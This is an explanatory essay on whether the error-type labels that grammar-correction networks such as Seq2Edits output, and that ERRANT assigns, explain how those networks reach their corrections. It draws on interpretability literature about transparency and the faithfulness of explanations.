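# Edit labels and model transparency: what a labelled correction reveals about the neural network that made it

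## What a labelled edit is and what its designers claimed for it

An edit label is a category that a text-correcting program attaches to a change it makes. For example, a program might label the change from "he dream" to "he dreams" as "subject-verb agreement" and the change from "lerning" to "learning" as "spelling". Some neural networks output labels with their corrections, and their designers have offered these labels as explanations. A writer who sees "subject-verb agreement" beside a correction can look up the rule and check her sentence against it. It is less clear whether the label tells her how the network arrived at the correction. The network computes its output from millions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, and nobody can tell why it made a correction by reading those numbers directly.

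### From rewriting to editing

The networks in question are sequence models: they read one sequence of words, or of pieces of words, and output another. Researchers first proposed them for translation. The network builds its output from left to right. At each step it gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the pieces already in the output. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of a whole output sentence y for a source sentence x:

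P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A search procedure then looks for an output sentence to which the network gives a high probability.

In a translation almost every output word is new, whereas a correction consists mostly of copies. Stahlberg and Kumar (2020), in *Seq2Edits*, use this faulty sentence as their running example:

> After many years he still dream to become a super hero .

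The corrected version is:

> After many years , he still dreams of becoming a super hero .

The corrected sentence has thirteen tokens (words and punctuation marks), and nine of them are already in the source. A model that rewrites the whole sentence needs a full step for each of those nine, picking "After" from a vocabulary of some 32,000 word pieces, then "many", then "years". In the data Stahlberg and Kumar used to train their correction model, only about a tenth of the tokens in a sentence changed. Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models*, start from the same observation and have a large language model predict only the parts to change.

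Models that work this way are called text-editing models. They output a list of changes, and a few lines of ordinary code copy the unchanged text. One example is Seq2Edits, which Stahlberg and Kumar built at Google Research. On sentences by advanced and native writers of English, which need few edits, it ran about five times as fast as a model that rewrites the whole sentence.

### Grammatical error correction and its scores

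Grammatical error correction is the task of turning a faulty sentence into a correct one, usually with as few changes as possible. The name is too narrow, as Bryant, Qorib and colleagues point out in their survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2023), because the task also covers spelling, punctuation and ill-chosen words. It isn't always clear what counts as an error. For example, the corrected sentence above leaves "super hero" as two words, which many editors would join. In practice, the human annotators who correct the test sentences decide, and most test sets include only one corrected version of each sentence, though several would often be acceptable.

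Researchers score a system by comparing its edits with the annotators' edits. Precision is the share of the system's edits that match one of the annotators'. Recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the system also made. Suppose the annotators made 12 edits in a short text. System A outputs 8 edits, and 6 of them match, so its precision is 75% and its recall 50%. System B outputs 18 edits, and 9 match, so its precision is 50% and its recall 75%. The usual combined score is F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

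F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

System A gets 68.2 and System B gets 53.6, on a scale from 0 to 100. If precision and recall were weighted equally, both would get 60. The scoring favours precision, reflecting a judgement that spoiling a correct phrase can be worse than leaving an error in place.

The choice of score can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave seven language models a plain instruction to fix errors, then an instruction to make minimal edits. With the second instruction, one model's recall fell from 53.8 to 31.9 while its precision rose from 49.6 to 65.6. Its F0.5 rose by almost four points, although it left far more errors uncorrected. A score that weighted precision and recall equally would have fallen by almost nine points. These scores don't take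 labels into account, so a system could reach an F0.5 of 100 with every label wrong or with no labels.

### The running example as a list of edits

Seq2Edits represents a correction as a list of triples, each containing a label, the position in the source sentence where the edit ends, and a replacement. The triples omit the start position because each edit begins where the previous one ended. Positions count tokens from the left, so position 3 is the point just after "years". SELF copies a stretch of the source unchanged, and the special replacement DEL deletes one.

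Stahlberg and Kumar write out the first two triples in the caption of their figure: (SELF, 3, SELF) and (PUNCT, 3, ","). For the other three changes, the definitions in their list of labels point to VERB:SVA (subject-verb agreement), PREP (preposition) and VERB:FORM (verb form). Applied in order, the triples rebuild the sentence like this:

| Triple | Source words covered | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
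| (SELF, 3, SELF) | After many years | After many years |
| (PUNCT, 3, ",") | none | After many years , |
| (SELF, 5, SELF) | he still | After many years , he still |
| (VERB:SVA, 6, "dreams") | dream | After many years , he still dreams |
| (PREP, 7, "of") | to | After many years , he still dreams of |
| (VERB:FORM, 8, "becoming") | become | After many years , he still dreams of becoming |
| (SELF, 12, SELF) | a super hero . | After many years , he still dreams of becoming a super hero . |

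The comma is an insertion. Its triple ends at position 3, where the previous triple also ended, so it covers no source words.

PREP is the most debatable of these labels. The "to" in "to become" marks an infinitive, so a grammarian could defend using PART, the list's label for particles, instead. Stahlberg and Kumar are inconsistent on a similar case, labelling one inserted "of" as PREP in a diagram and as PART in the matching list of triples.

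The ten-line procedure that rebuilds the sentence uses the label only to check for SELF. If the label is SELF, the procedure copies the source up to the end position. For any other label, it appends the replacement, unless the replacement is DEL. Changing PUNCT to SPELL in the second row, or VERB:SVA to WO (word order) in the fourth, would therefore produce the same corrected sentence. Stahlberg and Kumar trained some versions of the model without labels, so that each edit was just a position and a replacement.

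Other lists of edits would produce the same sentence. One could delete all twelve source tokens and insert the thirteen new ones. Stahlberg and Kumar mention that this is possible for any pair of sentences, though it is useless in practice. A more realistic alternative is to treat "to become" → "of becoming" as one edit with one label. Bryant and colleagues describe this choice for "has eating" → "was eaten", which annotators can record as one edit or two. A list of labelled edits is therefore one of several possible descriptions of the difference between two sentences, and somebody has to decide where each edit begins and ends.

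### Labels for operations and labels for errors

Many text-editing models use labels that name an operation. LaserTagger, a system from 2019, attaches KEEP, DELETE or APPEND to the words of the source. GECToR, from 2020, adds transformations for common grammatical changes, according to the short history of these models in *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In the running example, "After" and "many" would each get KEEP, "years" would get an instruction to append a comma, and "dream" could get an instruction to put the verb into its third-person form. Applying these labels produces the corrected sentence, so there would be no correction without them.

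An operation label need not identify the error, however. Lou and Akef (2026), in *STAGEET*, make this point about systems that put all their edits into one vocabulary, where a label specifies how the string should change but can leave open what sort of mistake the change repairs. For example, adding an "s" to "dream" repairs agreement in "he still dream" and noun number in "two dream". GECToR's grammatical transformations come closer to naming the error, since "put this verb into the third person" suggests an agreement error, but they are still instructions for a program.

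Labels such as SPELL and VERB:SVA name a kind of error but don't specify the correction. VERB:SVA, for subject-verb agreement, covers both "have" → "has" and "is" → "are", so a program also needs the replacement word to make the edit. Seq2Edits takes its error types from ERRANT, a rule-based tool that compares a faulty sentence with its correction and sorts each difference into one of 25 categories. Labels can also describe things other than errors. When Stahlberg and Kumar applied the model to text meant for speech synthesis, the labels CARDINAL and ORDINAL distinguished a 93 that should be read as "ninety three" from one that should be read as "ninety third".

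A later experiment illustrates what the error types cover. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, reversed the correction process by giving a model a clean sentence and a label and getting back a sentence with a mistake of that type. From "I'm learning a lot and the students are very friendly", the label SPELL produced "lerning", ORTH (spacing and capitals) produced "alot", VERB:SVA (subject-verb agreement) produced "the students is", and NOUN:NUM (noun number) produced "the student are". A teacher might well call that last phrase an agreement error and change "are" to "is". It counts as a number error only if the intended correction is "students", so the label depends on the correction as much as on the mistake.

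### Correction systems in 2026

The best correction systems are now large language models, and labelled edits mostly play a supporting role in them. Karpo and Chernodub report that Gemini 3.1-Pro, working from a prompt alone, reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on a standard English test. The best single model with additional training on the task, a version of Gemma 2, reached 78.70. Some of their prompts listed the 25 ERRANT categories as permitted changes. The list helped two of the three strongest models but not the models as a whole, and the prompt behind the 78.32 replaced it with plain-language advice on what to fix and what to leave alone. The program that refined the prompts also used ERRANT to find the types of error on which a model did worst. Smaller editing models remain in use. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) report that a retrained GECToR scored 73.1 on the same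 English test, with high precision and lower recall, against 75.7 for their own combination of a large model and a small one. For Arabic, Lou and Akef built a system that corrects spacing, then spelling, then word forms and word choice, then punctuation, with a separate set of labels for each stage. It set a new best result on one of the two Arabic tests they used. In other work, sentences are replacing labels. Chang and colleagues trained a model that reads an attempted correction of a Chinese sentence and writes out what the attempt missed, changed needlessly or repaired badly.

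### Two statements about the same label

Stahlberg and Kumar write that one drawback of ordinary sequence models is that they don't explain their output, and they offer the label as a remedy. In the introduction they write that the label "explains why that edit was proposed", and they give SPELL and subject-verb agreement as examples. They are more guarded in the discussion section, where they write that the labels improve "interpretability for the end-user" but decline to claim any insight into the model's internal mechanics. They write that the underlying network is "as much of a black-box as a regular full sequence model".

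Whether these statements conflict depends on what "why" means. If a student asks why a comma belongs after "After many years", a teacher can answer that writers often set off an introductory phrase with one. That reason holds no matter who made the edit or how they arrived at it. (The label PUNCT gives the student less, since it only classes the edit as punctuation and the student still has to find the rule.) If an engineer asks why the network output a comma, the answer has to identify which features of the source sentence made a difference, and through what steps in the network. The introduction is consistent with the discussion if it promises the teacher's kind of answer. But "why that edit was proposed" can also naturally describe the engineer's kind, which the discussion disclaims.

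The two answers can differ in the running example. Suppose the network outputs (VERB:SVA, 6, "dreams"). The label is correct as grammar, because "he" calls for "dreams". But the network may have produced "dreams" because some part of it tracks the subject of the verb, or because "still dreams of" is a common phrase in its training text. The label could be the same in both cases. Training does not guarantee either cause, since the labels the network learned to predict came from ERRANT, which compares two sentences and has no access to the network.

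A label might be evidence of the error in the sentence, of how a grammarian would classify the correction, or of the computation that produced the correction. It could be reliable evidence about the grammar but useless as evidence about the computation. Seq2Edits predicts the label before the replacement, so the label may influence which word it predicts, and measuring how much requires experiments on the network.

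## What explanation, interpretability and transparency mean

A person who asks why Seq2Edits changed "dream" to "dreams" may want to know about English, the input sentence or the network itself.

| Question | Possible answer for "dream" → "dreams" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule of English did the source break? | "He" needs the verb form that ends in "-s" | The two sentences and a grammar book |
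| Which features of the input moved the model? | The word "he", or the phrase "still dream" | Changing those words to see whether the output changes |
| Which internal steps produced the output? | One layer registered a singular subject, and a later layer used that to pick the ending | Measuring and altering values inside the network |

The label VERB:SVA, for subject-verb agreement, explains a correction in terms of English grammar. ERRANT assigns such labels using only the faulty and corrected sentences. In *METC*, Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk (2026) built a newer tool that does the same for several languages, giving each correction one of 42 labels. They checked how closely its labels matched those in existing collections of corrections, and had a language model judge whether each label described its edit. Neither check requires knowledge of the system that made the correction.

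Disputes over labels, such as whether to label "to" → "of" as PREP or PART, are also about grammar. Bryant and colleagues use PART when they reprint the running example.

A label that the network predicts does carry some information about the network. If the network outputs VERB:SVA here, it can classify this edit much as ERRANT would. But this ability is consistent with almost any account of how the network arrived at "dreams".

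### Following the computation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which is useful information about a model that may not explain how the model works.

In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Even the smaller version of Seq2Edits fails this test. It has 53 million parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary, and a person who handled one per second would need about 20 months to get through them once. Seq2Edits also lacks what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, which concerns training. For a linear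 model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee, with or without edit labels.

Lipton's remaining kind of transparency, decomposability, is harder to judge. It requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The label seems to provide some of this, because the network computes VERB:SVA before it selects "dreams" and passes the label to the layers that make the selection. The network's millions of other values have no names, so the network as a whole isn't decomposable. Even the named part needs checking, because names can mislead. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes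 old age into account. The value named VERB:SVA might carry the information that the verb must agree with "he", or it might indicate little more than that some change is needed.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the effects of the hardware and the data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code.

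The short procedure that turns Seq2Edits' triples into a sentence is both functionally and structurally transparent, since a reader can carry it out by hand. An engineer who had the parameters of the network that chooses the triples could trace every multiplication that led to "dreams". But Creel argues that such a trace doesn't explain how a learned algorithm produces its result, so the engineer would still lack functional transparency. The label VERB:SVA suggests an algorithm (find the subject, check its number, choose the ending) but doesn't show that the network follows it.

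The label contributes a little to run transparency. It records a choice the network made in this run before choosing the replacement, much like a line in a program's log. It leaves out the influence of the training data, which can matter more. Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network associated with dumbbells, and found arms attached to the weights. The researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it. A correction network that had learned "dreams" from the phrase "still dreams of" would have a similar flaw, which the label VERB:SVA would not reveal.

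Some designers avoid the difficulty by building a model that people can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use such models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system to predict, from more than 130 factors, whether a person will be arrested again. A model consisting of only three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well, and anyone can read its whole computation.

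Rudin's claim that this sacrifices little accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as age. She grants that deep learning brings major gains on images, and raw text is more like an image than a table. The history of grammatical error correction supports this. Bryant and colleagues describe earlier systems with a separate classifier for each type of error, such as prepositions or noun number. In such a system, the label "preposition" also identifies the classifier that made the change, so it is evidence about the mechanism. Researchers gave these systems up because each classifier covered only a few possible corrections and relied on the surrounding words being right. In Seq2Edits, a single network makes every edit, and the label VERB:SVA doesn't identify any component of it.

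Seq2Edits is still arguably interpretable in Rudin's sense, because her definition is broad. It covers any model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects the structure of its subject, from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Seq2Edits must predict a label before it predicts a word, which is a light constraint. But Rudin also expects an interpretable model's explanations to match what the model computes, and predicting the label first can't guarantee that.

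### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim. Attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each input word, were treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

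A correct VERB:SVA label is plausible to a reader who knows the term. It also counts as post-hoc interpretability in Lipton's sense, if "post-hoc" describes the kind of information rather than when it is produced. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction. In one of Lipton's examples, which resembles the edit label, researchers trained one model to choose moves and another to describe the first model's strategy in words, using explanations from human players. The descriptions could sound right without matching the reasons for the moves. Seq2Edits also learned its labels from an outside source, but the same network predicts both the label and the word, so the two could more easily have a real connection.

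Whether the label VERB:SVA is faithful remains undecided, and checking it against a grammar book won't settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They reject comparison with human-supplied correct answers for a similar reason. Stahlberg and Kumar gave explainability as their reason for measuring how often their network's labels were accurate, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they were measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

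The word "dreams" illustrates the difference because it can be a verb or a plural noun. Suppose a network mistook the verb "dream" for a noun and made it plural. The label NOUN:NUM (noun number) would then be faithful, but a comparison with ERRANT would mark it wrong. The same comparison would mark VERB:SVA correct, even though that label would misdescribe what the network did.

An explanation can improve users' results without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them that the answer was wrong. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

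Researchers who test faithfulness rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't endorse. One is that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Rudin gives a counterexample. Criminal record and age correlate with race in her data, so a rule that mentions race could closely match the predictions of a model that uses only record and age, yet give a false account of how the model works. Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. On that assumption, if a network put VERB:SVA on "he still dream" and VERB:FORM on "she still dream", at least one label would be unfaithful. Consistent labels would prove little, since a good imitation of ERRANT would be consistent too. A third assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, applies to explanations that highlight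 words. It doesn't directly apply to a label, which doesn't identify any word as the cause.

Perfect faithfulness may be unattainable. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace the model. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. The label VERB:SVA, for example, might be a good guide to the network when the subject is next to the verb and a poor one when a long phrase separates them. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate qualities, and also checks whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

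### Two later claims about labels

Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, which Bryant and colleagues don't do in their survey. They write that labels like those of Seq2Edits "add interpretability to the process", which is true if it means that the reader gets a classification of each edit. They also credit edit-based systems in general with adding "much needed transparency and explainability to the correction process". The list of edits does show that the network kept "he still" and replaced "dream", but it doesn't explain why the network chose "dreams". Bryant and colleagues themselves call neural models, which include Seq2Edits, "almost completely uninterpretable".

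The cause of a user's error lies in the user's sentence, so a label can be used to explain that "he" and "dream" don't agree without making the network any less opaque. The wording of Bryant and colleagues' survey suggests how explaining an error became mixed with explaining a model's decision. The survey says that it is nearly impossible to determine the reasoning behind a neural model's decision, and that this is a particular problem for anyone who wants to explain the cause of an error to a user.

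Researchers in this field often use "interpretability" in a more modest sense, to mean analysing a system's behaviour. As Lou and Akef describe the practice, researchers sort the system's edits into error types after the correction. They might then find that it catches most agreement errors but misses most errors of word choice. This is useful knowledge about what the system does, and researchers can get it without examining its internals.

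Qorib, Aji and Ng (2024) make a stronger claim in *Efficient and Interpretable Grammatical Error Correction with Mixture of Experts*. Their network contains a router, which predicts an error type for each token and also decides which of seven sub-networks will process it. They trained the router with an extra penalty for wrong error types, the "error type loss", and conclude that this loss "makes our model interpretable by producing corrections with error types". Taken literally, this makes the model interpretable in the same sense as Seq2Edits, since the user gets a label with the correction. The router's predictions matched the reference labels 92.5% of the time.

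Qorib and colleagues also claim that the error types can help developers find the cause of a mistake. This is a claim about the mechanism, and they have more relevant evidence for it. With the extra penalty, the router sent punctuation errors mainly to one pair of sub-networks and preposition errors to another. Without it, two sub-networks handled almost every type. The error type is therefore associated with the path a token takes through the network, whereas a label on the output alone doesn't support a similar conclusion. The evidence is limited, because the router produces the predicted type and the choice of path as separate outputs, so one could be right while the other is wrong. Knowing the path also doesn't explain how a sub-network arrives at "dreams". And the version without the penalty corrected text about as well, so networks organised quite differently inside can perform similarly.

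### When a justification is enough

There is a good case that users of correction software don't need any of this. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge they need to explain it. Explanations in terms of hardware, mathematics or reasons are equally legitimate, and different people need different ones. A list of the network's parameters would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a student. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching and justification among the purposes of explanation. People also fail all of Lipton's tests of transparency, and Lipton writes that, for all anyone knows, people may decide by one process and explain by another. Teachers explain corrections without describing their own brains, so it would be odd to accept "the verb must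 agree with its subject" from a teacher and demand more from a program.

This argument succeeds for a student who wants to learn the rule, because she can check the correction without knowing how the network found it.

The argument fails for anyone who wants to predict what the network will do next, because a reason that justifies a decision need not be what caused it. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" that disguised racial discrimination. A network that relied on the phrase "still dreams of" could also change "dream" to "dreams" in the correct sentence "Many people still dream of becoming rich", perhaps with the label VERB:SVA.

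Zednik allows different kinds of explanation, but that doesn't close this gap. Even an explanation in terms of reasons has to cite something that accounts for the system's output. "The subject is singular" explains the network's output only if a plural subject would have led to a different one.

Stahlberg and Kumar give a real example in which a justified edit is a poor guide to what the network does with the rest of the sentence. A learner had written that travel by car "are" more convenient "as give the chance to you to be independent". The network changed "are" to "is" and correctly labelled the edit VERB:SVA (subject-verb agreement), but left "give" unchanged. They think their model is weaker at producing fluent English than one that rewrites the whole sentence, and report that combining several networks fixed the error. The learner had also left out the subject "it", which makes "give"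 harder to correct, so the failure is weak evidence about how the network handles agreement. Still, a reader who took the label to mean that the network applies an agreement rule would have expected "gives".

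## How error-type labels are defined and assigned

Seq2Edits learned to put VERB:SVA on edits such as "are" → "is" from examples that ERRANT had labelled, so the meaning of the label depends on ERRANT's rules. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) introduced ERRANT in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* because correction systems of the time output plain sentences, which let researchers measure how well a system did overall but not which kinds of error it handled well. ERRANT takes a source sentence and its correction, which can come from a person or any program, then identifies the edits and labels each one.

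### From two sentences to a list of edits

ERRANT starts by running both sentences through spaCy, a language-processing program that gives each word a part of speech, a lemma (its dictionary form, such as "dream" for "dreams") and a grammatical role. It then pairs up the words of the two sentences at the lowest total cost. An unchanged word costs nothing, and inserting or deleting a word costs 1. Bryant (2019), in *Automatic annotation of error types for grammatical error correction*, sets the cost of replacing one word with another by adding three numbers:

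- 0 if the words share a lemma, and 0.499 if they don't;
- 0 if they share a part of speech, 0.25 if they differ but both are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and 0.5 otherwise;
- the proportion of characters that differ, from 0 to 1.

In the running example, the penalty for changing "dream" to "dreams" is about 0.17, because only one character in six differs, and the penalty for changing "become" to "becoming" is 0.375. Replacing "to" with "of" has a much higher penalty. But the penalty for a replacement can't exceed 1.999, so it is always lower than the penalty of 2 for a deletion plus an insertion. ERRANT therefore pairs each of these words with its replacement and treats the comma as an insertion.

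Pairing handles one word at a time, but about 20–30% of the edits in two large collections of learner English have more than one word on at least one side. ERRANT applies ten rules in a fixed order to decide which neighbouring changes belong together. One rule merges changes that differ only in spacing, so "wide spread" → "widespread" becomes a single edit. Others separate adjacent replacements, so "dream to become" → "dreams of becoming" becomes three edits.

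Bryant compared ERRANT's edits with those that human annotators had marked in several collections. ERRANT scored between 76 and 85 out of 100, with precision and recall weighted equally. Some mismatches are reasonable alternatives, but others are failures. For example, ERRANT produces two edits instead of one for "wide spraed" because the misspelling stops the spacing rule from applying.

ERRANT can also miss a reordering when a word moves a long way. Reordering a group of words costs one less than the number of words in the group, so "only can" → "can only" costs 1 and gets the label WO, for word order. Suppose a teacher changes "I saw yesterday the old man" to "I saw the old man yesterday". Reordering four words would cost 3, but deleting "yesterday" and inserting it again costs only 2, so ERRANT would report one unnecessary word and one missing word. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with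 Large Language Models* (2023) lists this problem among its reasons for not using ERRANT.

### From an edit to a label

ERRANT chooses among 25 main labels using about 50 rules.

| What the label describes | Labels |
|---|---|
| Part of speech of the changed words | ADJ, ADV, CONJ, DET, NOUN, PART, PREP, PRON, PUNCT, VERB |
| Grammatical form of a word | ADJ:FORM, NOUN:INFL, NOUN:NUM, NOUN:POSS, VERB:FORM, VERB:INFL, VERB:SVA, VERB:TENSE |
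| Something else about the words | CONTR (contractions), MORPH (related words such as "quick" and "quickly"), ORTH, SPELL, WO, OTHER |
| An error that the annotator couldn't correct | UNK |

A prefix can show whether a word was missing (M), unnecessary (U) or in need of replacement (R), bringing the total number of labels to 55. Seq2Edits omits the prefixes. Matiddi and colleagues also omit them in their newer labelling tool, because anyone can get this information from the edit itself.

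If all the words in an edit have the same part of speech, that is the default label, so "big" → "wide" gets ADJ. More specific rules can override it. Bryant and colleagues illustrate the rules for verbs with six faulty versions of "He is asleep now". The correction is "is" every time, and the program runs through a series of checks until one of them settles the label:

| Source word | Check that settles the label | Label |
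|---|---|---|
| IS | Do the words differ only in capitals? Yes | ORTH |
| iss | Is the source word a real word? No | SPELL |
| has | Do the words share a lemma? No | VERB |
| being | Is either word an "-ing" form or a participle? Yes | VERB:FORM |
| was | Is either word in the past tense? Yes | VERB:TENSE |
| are | Is either word a third-person present form, like "is"? Yes | VERB:SVA |

None of these checks involves finding the verb's subject, "He". In this version of the list, which Bryant and colleagues say is somewhat simplified, "are" → "is" gets the label "subject-verb agreement" by elimination. The label is usually right, because there are few other reasons to make that change, but it records a relation between two forms of the verb, not between the verb and its subject.

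The same checks give VERB:SVA for "dream" → "dreams", PUNCT for the comma, and VERB:FORM for "become" → "becoming". For "to" → "of", the written definitions suggest PREP, but the rules point to PART. Bryant included a rule that assigns PART whenever one word is tagged as a particle and the other as a preposition, because the tagger often confuses the two in edits such as "look at" → "look for". But spaCy also tags the "to" of an infinitive as a particle, so the rule applies to "to become" as well. Because PART is a side effect of this tagging convention, a student who looked up particles in a grammar book would learn little about her mistake.

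### How well the labels fit

Bryant and colleagues had no correct answers to check the labels against, because their categories were new. They asked five researchers in the field to judge ERRANT's labels for 200 randomly chosen edits, half from exam scripts and half from the test essays of a 2014 competition. The researchers rated a label "Good" if it was the most appropriate one, "Acceptable" if it was appropriate but probably not the best, and "Bad" if it was inappropriate. Of the ratings, 86.3% were Good, 10.0% Acceptable and 3.7% Bad. The most generous rater chose Good for 92.0% of the edits and the strictest for 82.5%. Agreement between raters was 0.724 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

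Judging a label that someone else has proposed is easier than choosing one of 25, and it may make raters lenient. A newer study by Matiddi and colleagues used a similar method and got lower ratings. Twelve professional annotators, given a plain description of each label, rated 71.1% of ERRANT's English labels Good, 21.4% Acceptable and 7.5% Bad. They rated 70.9% of human annotators' labels Good and 9.4% Bad, so ERRANT seems to label English edits about as well as people do. When two people rated the same label, they agreed only 65.1% of the time.

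According to Bryant and colleagues, most of the Bad ratings in 2017 came from tagging or parsing mistakes. For example, "ring" → "rings" could be labelled NOUN:NUM (noun number) or VERB:SVA, depending on whether the words are tagged as nouns or verbs. "Dream" → "dreams" carries the same risk. If spaCy tagged both words as nouns, the label would be NOUN:NUM. If it tagged only "dream" as a noun, the edit could be labelled MORPH, as happens with "catch" → "catching" when "catch" is tagged as a noun.

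The SPELL label depends on a dictionary. ERRANT uses a British word list, so it labels "color" → "colour" as a spelling error, although "color" is correct in American English. ERRANT can also miss a misspelling that happens to be a real word. Korre and Pavlopoulos (2020), in their paper *ERRANT*, found the edit "dong" → "doing" labelled OTHER, probably because "dong" (the Vietnamese currency) is in the dictionary.

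Korre and Pavlopoulos found many more edits that could have had a more specific label under OTHER, the most common label in the exam scripts they studied. They relabelled 39 of the first 100 sentences with such an edit. For example, one learner wrote that a restaurant "was closed because unknown reasons", and the correction replaced "because" with "for". Korre and Pavlopoulos would call this a preposition error. ERRANT labelled it OTHER because "because" is a conjunction and the default rule requires the same part of speech on both sides. For the correction of "Your sincerely" to "Yours sincerely", they suggested either PRON or SPELL. If the 39% held for the whole collection, 2,724 edits would need a new label, but the sample wasn't random and they don't report that a second person checked the new labels.

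The size of OTHER also depends on which categories the scheme includes. *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020) describes a scheme with labels for changes from one part of speech to another, which assigns a more specific class to about 60% of the edits that ERRANT labels OTHER. Even a well-defined category can be a matter of choice. ERRANT counts "could" → "should" as a tense error, but Bryant concedes that "modal error" would also make sense. He calls most such schemes "largely arbitrary in design", and two older ones differ widely in size, with 77 and 28 categories.

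### What a label can reveal about the corrector

Bryant and colleagues used ERRANT to compare the twelve systems in the 2014 competition. Five never successfully removed an unnecessary word, although such words made up about a quarter of the errors. One of those five still came third overall. One team's rule-based system was the best at agreement errors, and a system built from trained classifiers was not far behind. ERRANT produced these results from the systems' output alone. When the rule-based system and the classifiers both changed "are" to "is", ERRANT labelled both edits VERB:SVA.

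A short calculation shows how far this goes. Let X be the source sentence, Y the correction, T the label and M the internals of whatever made the correction. ERRANT computes the label from the two sentences by a fixed procedure, f:

T = f(X, Y)

The procedure includes spaCy's tags, the word list and the rules. In information theory, H stands for uncertainty, and the mutual information I is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For somebody who already has the source and the correction, the label's information about the internals is:

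I(T; M | X, Y) = H(T | X, Y) − H(T | X, Y, M) = 0 − 0 = 0

Both uncertainties are zero because anyone with the two sentences can run ERRANT and get the label, whether or not they know anything about M. The label therefore adds nothing to what the sentences already reveal about the corrector.

Suppose two programs correct the sentence "After many years he still dream to become a super hero ." in the same way. One is a lookup table that stores the sentence with its correction and leaves any sentence it hasn't stored unchanged. The other is a neural network with millions of parameters. Because their outputs are identical, ERRANT gives both sets of edits the same labels: PUNCT, VERB:SVA, PART and VERB:FORM. The labels therefore don't help a reader work out which program made the correction. She could try entering "She still dream to become a pilot ." The lookup table would return it unchanged,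 while the network might correct it, and she could see that difference in the outputs without any labels.

The calculation assumes that the reader has both sentences. A teacher who received only a month's totals for each label could learn from them that a program fixes many agreement errors and few preposition errors. But those totals summarize the program's edits, so they can't contain more information about the program than the edits do.

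ERRANT's own decisions are much easier to trace. Bryant and colleagues claim that one can always determine precisely why ERRANT gave an edit its label, unlike with labels chosen by people or trained models. This is true of the rules, but they rely on tags from spaCy, whose tagger is itself a trained model. Tracing a label also explains only what the labelling program did, not why the network wrote "dreams".

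### Learning to imitate the rules

The labels Seq2Edits outputs with its corrections are different because the network computes them itself. They depend on M, so the calculation doesn't rule out that they carry information about the network. Whether they do depends partly on what the network learned to predict.

To prepare the training data, Stahlberg and Kumar ran ERRANT on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. For the running example, the network would receive the faulty sentence and learn to give ERRANT's labels a high probability. Those labels were fixed before training, so they did not depend on how the network would come to produce "dreams". Training penalised the network for departing from ERRANT's labels, but never for giving a label that misdescribed its own computation. It also encouraged the network to learn ERRANT's quirks, such as the British word list and the use of PART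 for "to" → "of".

ERRANT classifies a finished correction, whereas Seq2Edits predicts the label before the replacement word, so it has to predict how ERRANT would classify a correction it hasn't yet generated.

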